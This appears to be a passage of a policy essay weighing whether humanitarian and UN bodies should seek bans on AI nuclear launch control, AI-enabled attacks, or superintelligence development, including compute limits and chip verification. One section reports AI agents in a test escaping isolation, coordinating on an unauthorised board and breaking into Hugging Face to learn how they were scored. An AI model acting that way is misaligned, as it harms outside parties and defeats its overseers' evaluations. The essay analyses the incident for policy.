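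On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this alone. He said the purpose was "not to stop innovation or spread fear".

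The wording of the call leaves room for delay. In the text allAfrica carried, Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions", whereas Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. Governments spent a week in Geneva that same month on a similar dispute, over whether to negotiate on autonomous weapons or only consider them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to press.

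Guterres can draw on two new UN bodies. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The panel warned in June 2026 that AI could do catastrophic damage whether or not people use it maliciously, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July. Guterres said that 111 of the countries attending had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

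The UN Human Rights Office has concentrated on autonomous weapons. On 23 September 2026 it sponsored a forum in New York with the ICRC, six governments, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that speakers urged states to open negotiations at the CCW conference in November. Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, so the Human Rights Office could take up many harms from AI that lie outside the ICRC's mandate. The Elders warn that armies are putting commercial AI into weapons prematurely, and they also object to mass surveillance and discrimination.

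Some governments have gone as far as Guterres. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Companies have accepted weaker commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call in November 2026 and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak.

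The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It lists dangers such as engineered pandemics and large-scale manipulation but leaves governments to decide what conduct to prohibit. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any such lines.

The other campaign asks for an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, governments would lift the ban only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and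 Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

### Seven questions from the weapons cases

The ICRC has never published a test for deciding when to ask for a ban. The questions below are an inference from the weapons cases and have no official standing:

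- **Mandate:** Do governments accept that the institution has a role in this matter?
- **Evidence:** Can it document the harm, or at least show how the harm would come about?
- **Legal rule:** Does the technology break or strain a rule that states already accept?
- **Usefulness:** How much would armies, companies or the public have to give up?
- **Definition:** Can negotiators describe what they are banning without also banning things they want to keep?
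- **Allies and forum:** Who would press for the ban, where would states negotiate it, and who could block it?
- **Compliance:** Would members keep to the ban once they wanted the technology, and would anyone notice if they did not?

A proposed ban does not need a good answer to every question. Blinding lasers had hardly any victims, and military engineers told the ICRC in a January 1994 consultation that mines were indispensable. Some answers also matter more than others, since demand for a weapon has predicted compliance better than the stage at which states banned it. The table applies the questions to three proposals, assuming the ICRC would make the call.

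| Question | No AI control over nuclear launch | Ban on AI-enabled attacks on people | Ban on developing superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Strong; the ICRC has opposed nuclear weapons since 1950 | Strong; it concerns how armies fight | Weak; most development is civilian |
| Evidence | Hiroshima shows the harm, but no machine has launched a weapon | Injuries from mines; no confirmed attack by a fully autonomous weapon | Forecasts, and incidents with less capable systems |
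| Legal rule | Limits on use, but none on who or what decides | Distinction, proportionality and precaution, though states dispute what they require | None that names it |
| Usefulness | Low for most nuclear states | High and rising | Potentially enormous |
| Definition | Clear for the launch decision, unclear for warning systems | Clear if software picks the victim, unclear if it only advises | Unclear; computing power is a rough substitute |
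| Allies and forum | The UN Secretary-General; nine states must agree | Many states; consensus in the CCW | Scientists and public figures; the United States and China must agree |
| Compliance | Outsiders cannot inspect command systems, but each state has its own reason to comply | Outsiders can seldom tell whether software chose a target | Possible if inspectors can track AI chips |

A rule against AI control over nuclear launch has the strongest case, largely because governments would give up little by accepting it. Leaders have an interest in keeping the decision to start a nuclear war for themselves, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might still want an automatic response, and the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for that purpose.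 Even under the rule, a president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would make the decision personally, but might do little more than approve what the system reports. Droege described the same problem with decision support systems.

The strong version of the proposal on attacks would ban weapons that select and strike people without a person choosing the target, as the ICRC has sought since 2021. The weak version would cover "AI-enabled" attacks more broadly, which could include those using a rifle sight that steadies a soldier's aim or software that helps analysts search drone footage. Armies would not give up all of these tools, and some may reduce mistakes. The ICRC was probably right to ask for human judgement in decisions that use such tools, rather than a ban on the tools. But because it is hard to prove that a commander exercised judgement,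 a treaty would have to set conditions that investigators could check afterwards, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target or a record of the reasons for approving it.

### Defining superintelligence

Superintelligence is much harder to define than a mine. The Future of Life Institute defines it by an effect, outperforming humans at nearly everything, which nobody can confirm until someone has built the system. Inspectors would need something to check before then.

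Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Under their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, states would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

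Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and few companies can make them. Inspectors could therefore look for the chips to check compliance with an agreement on frontier AI, whereas the protocol on blinding laser weapons contains no procedure for checking compliance.

The limit itself is less satisfactory. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about four and five times the proposed maximum computing respectively, so developers could no longer train models as large as some that are already public. And because algorithms improve, models trained at the limit will become more capable each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research. Researchers can work on algorithms with far less equipment than they need to train a frontier model, so breaches would be much harder to detect. It would also be harder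 to define the restricted research without stopping harmless work.

Negotiators have used rough proxies for harm before, such as the cluster munitions treaty's limits on the number and weight of submunitions. Those limits still work because old shells do not improve, but a limit on computing power for AI would need constant revision as the technology improves. Scher and colleagues propose letting a council led by the United States and China change it.

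This makes their plan more like an arms control agreement between rivals than the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Canada could open the mine treaty for signature without the United States or Russia because each new member destroyed its own mines and stopped laying them. If a hundred countries without a frontier AI company banned superintelligence, hardly anything would change. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

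### General benefits and private developers

Mines are only weapons, but a frontier model can write software, help to design a drug and pick out targets, which makes it hard to ban the dangerous use by banning the product. Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models, but their plan would mean losing the benefits of future ones. They acknowledge this loss, and also that the agreement would give up the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control. The laser protocol involved no comparable losses, since armies kept their rangefinders.

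Companies made mines and blinding lasers but sold them mostly to governments, which could end the business by refusing to buy. AI companies have civilian customers all over the world. Guterres said in Barbados that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that the institutions founded after the Second World War were not properly equipped for the change.

Countries without frontier companies still have some influence as buyers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the summit that a country should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that sellers should have to accept this as a condition of sale. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they could sell in a market. These ideas resemble the bans on transfer in the weapons treaties, except that buyers would impose the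 restrictions. They would probably work better in a large market such as the European Union's than in Barbados, where a company would lose little revenue by leaving.

According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. A warning from someone who expects to profit from the product they build deserves attention because it seems to go against their interest, but a slowdown could also protect the companies already in front. Humanitarian organisations have dealt with experts with conflicts of interest before, such as the military engineers who advised the ICRC on mines.

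### Harm outside war

The ICRC's legal tools mostly apply to armed conflict. The rules on superfluous injury and indiscriminate weapons would not apply if a criminal used an AI model to design a pathogen, or if a company lost control of a model in peacetime. The Martens Clause is also part of the law of war, and a petition with tens of thousands of signatures does not extend it to a civilian technology.

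The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand or predict, and this part of its reasoning does fit frontier AI closely. According to Scher and colleagues, engineers do not write a frontier model's behaviour line by line, so nobody can be certain why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. If they are right, an army that let such a model select and attack targets would be using a weapon the ICRC already considers unlawful. The ICRC could make this argument to governments without mentioning superintelligence, but it could not use it against a company that sells the model to banks.

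Other institutions have wider mandates. The Red Cross Movement includes a Federation that responds to disasters in peacetime, and the Movement has already voiced concern about military technologies in a joint resolution. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue deal with AI in general. The Security Council's permanent members, however, disagree about how far it should take up new technologies. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, found that these divisions had limited formal agreement there.

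### Disputed forecasts

The ICRC could predict what a laser would do to an eye because laboratory accidents had already shown it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have no such accidents to draw on, so they rely on reasoning about how such a system might behave and on surveys of experts.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI came to outperform humans at every task. The comparison with nuclear power is uneven because engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from records of how often valves and pumps fail, while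 experts have no such records to inform their guesses about extinction.

Still, a guess that many informed people share is a reason for caution when the possible loss is so great. The disagreement also has political effects. In September 2026 Donald Trump played down the risk and Guterres then raised the alarm, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). An institution that cited a probability of extinction would have to defend it against governments with their own experts. The ICRC made that mistake with its forecast of laser casualties. An institution can argue that a machine should not launch nuclear weapons without estimating the risk of extinction.

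### What the Hugging Face break-in can show

The clearest evidence about loss of control comes from actual incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

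The incident shows that agents can cross a boundary their developer set, coordinate with one another and attack an outside organisation without anyone ordering it. This is stronger evidence than the campaign against autonomous weapons had at its launch in 2013. The incident also suggests that laboratory safeguards can perform worse in practice than their makers expect, as bomblet fuses did.

The incident in which AI agents attacked a website to learn about a test does not show what a much more capable system would try to do, or whether its developer could stop it. Seizing power over people would be a far more extreme act, although someone who expects the worst may reasonably see the same tendency in both. A failure rate also cannot be calculated from a single incident. Clearance teams in Lebanon could compare the number of duds with the number of bomblets fired, but outsiders do not know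 how many tests AI companies run or how many go wrong. Guterres asked in Barbados for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which would supply some of the missing figures.

Unlike investigators of a drone strike, METR could examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Future investigators may have less evidence. Security Council Report points out that linking a cyberattack to a particular device often does not reveal who ordered it. With AI agents, investigators would also have to consider the possibility that nobody ordered the attack.

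The break-in raises a question that ICRC lawyers ask about weapons, which is whether the law is inadequate or people are ignoring good law. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court agrees, governments could argue that ordinary liability law is enough for incidents of this size. A court can order compensation after a break-in but could do much less after a catastrophe, which is when the ICRC's argument from incapacity would apply.

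### The case for an early call

Security Council Report warns that the dangers of new technologies may become fully visible only after they are in wide use, when the risks may be harder to contain. The history of mines supports this, since armies had already laid tens of millions by the time surgeons had counted the injured.

Scher and colleagues add a practical reason for urgency. States could monitor frontier training today because it requires many scarce chips. If developers learn to train powerful models with less hardware, or if many more companies start making the chips, inspectors may no longer be able to detect the training. On this view, governments should at least build the means of verification now, even if they later decide against a halt. This is a better argument than one based on a predicted date for superintelligence, because governments can check how many chips a frontier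 model needs.

The strongest argument against early calls is that they have succeeded only when states did not much want the technology. An early call can also recommend the wrong remedy, as the ICRC's Kosovo report did when it proposed self-destruct devices for bomblets. If an institution had endorsed a particular computing limit in 2023, better algorithms would have made it outdated by now.

Campaigners have asked for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists agreed that development was safe. Unlike the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, which ran for five years, it would not expire on a set date, but a government could still withdraw from it.

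### The case for regulation without a ban

Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned public trust because governments held those industries accountable. Governments regulated them without abolishing them, and people kept the benefits. By this argument, states should require testing, independent evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, and prohibit only particular uses, such as control over nuclear weapons.

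Rules on frontier AI companies should be easier to enforce than rules on the use of landmines, which the ICRC concluded could not work. Thousands of soldiers and guerrillas laid mines, often in a hurry, whereas a few companies train frontier models in large data centres that inspectors could visit.

Scher and colleagues reply, reasonably, that regulators can certify an aircraft because they can tell a safe one from an unsafe one, but nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Inspectors who relied on such tests could approve a dangerous model, much as armies trusted the M85 bomblet after trials on flat, open ground.

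Governments could place the burden of proof on developers, as the cluster munitions treaty did, and refuse to license a model until its developer had shown that it was safe. If nobody could show this for sufficiently powerful models, licensing would amount to a ban on such models. Supporters of strict regulation and of a conditional ban therefore disagree less about the rule than about whether developers can meet it. The agreement that executives signed with Trump in September 2026 is looser. The Brussels Times describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation, which would leave the companies to judge their own products.

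### The case for saying nothing

The ICRC needs the trust of every army, and the United States and China are competing over AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement they propose. If the ICRC endorsed it, officials in Washington could reasonably ask whether the organisation had breached its neutrality by taking a side in a political contest.

The ICRC has little special knowledge of frontier AI. Its views on mines carried weight because its surgeons had operated on the victims, and its views on nuclear war because its delegates had worked in Hiroshima. It employs lawyers and medical staff, who know no more than other educated people about whether engineers can control a superintelligent system. If the ICRC adopted the more dramatic forecasts about AI and they proved wrong, governments would have an excuse to ignore it on autonomous weapons,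 a subject it has studied.

Support from a gatekeeper such as the ICRC matters most to a cause that others have ignored, but frontier AI already has publicity. Heads of state hold summits on it, and supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The ICRC would add some authority, but it would also move closer to a campaign. It has already sponsored a forum with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement. The two largely agree on autonomous weapons, and governments might find it harder to tell them apart if the ICRC repeated the institute's other demands.

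Neutrality has never required humanitarian institutions to stay silent about dangers to everyone. The ICRC asked states to prohibit nuclear weapons in 1950, when the United States and the Soviet Union both had them and were already rivals. When officials dismissed blinding lasers as science fiction in 1986, the ICRC kept raising the subject despite the risk to its reputation. If humanitarian institutions stay silent about frontier AI, other people will decide what counts as acceptable, and armies may adopt frontier models before anyone has worked out how the law applies.

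But both of those examples concerned weapons. They show that the ICRC can speak early and on politically sensitive subjects within its mandate, not that it should take a position on civilian research. The argument for silence is persuasive on a ban on superintelligence but weak on nuclear launch, where a public request would add nothing to what the ICRC has long believed about the consequences, and where the leaders of the two main rivals have already accepted the principle.
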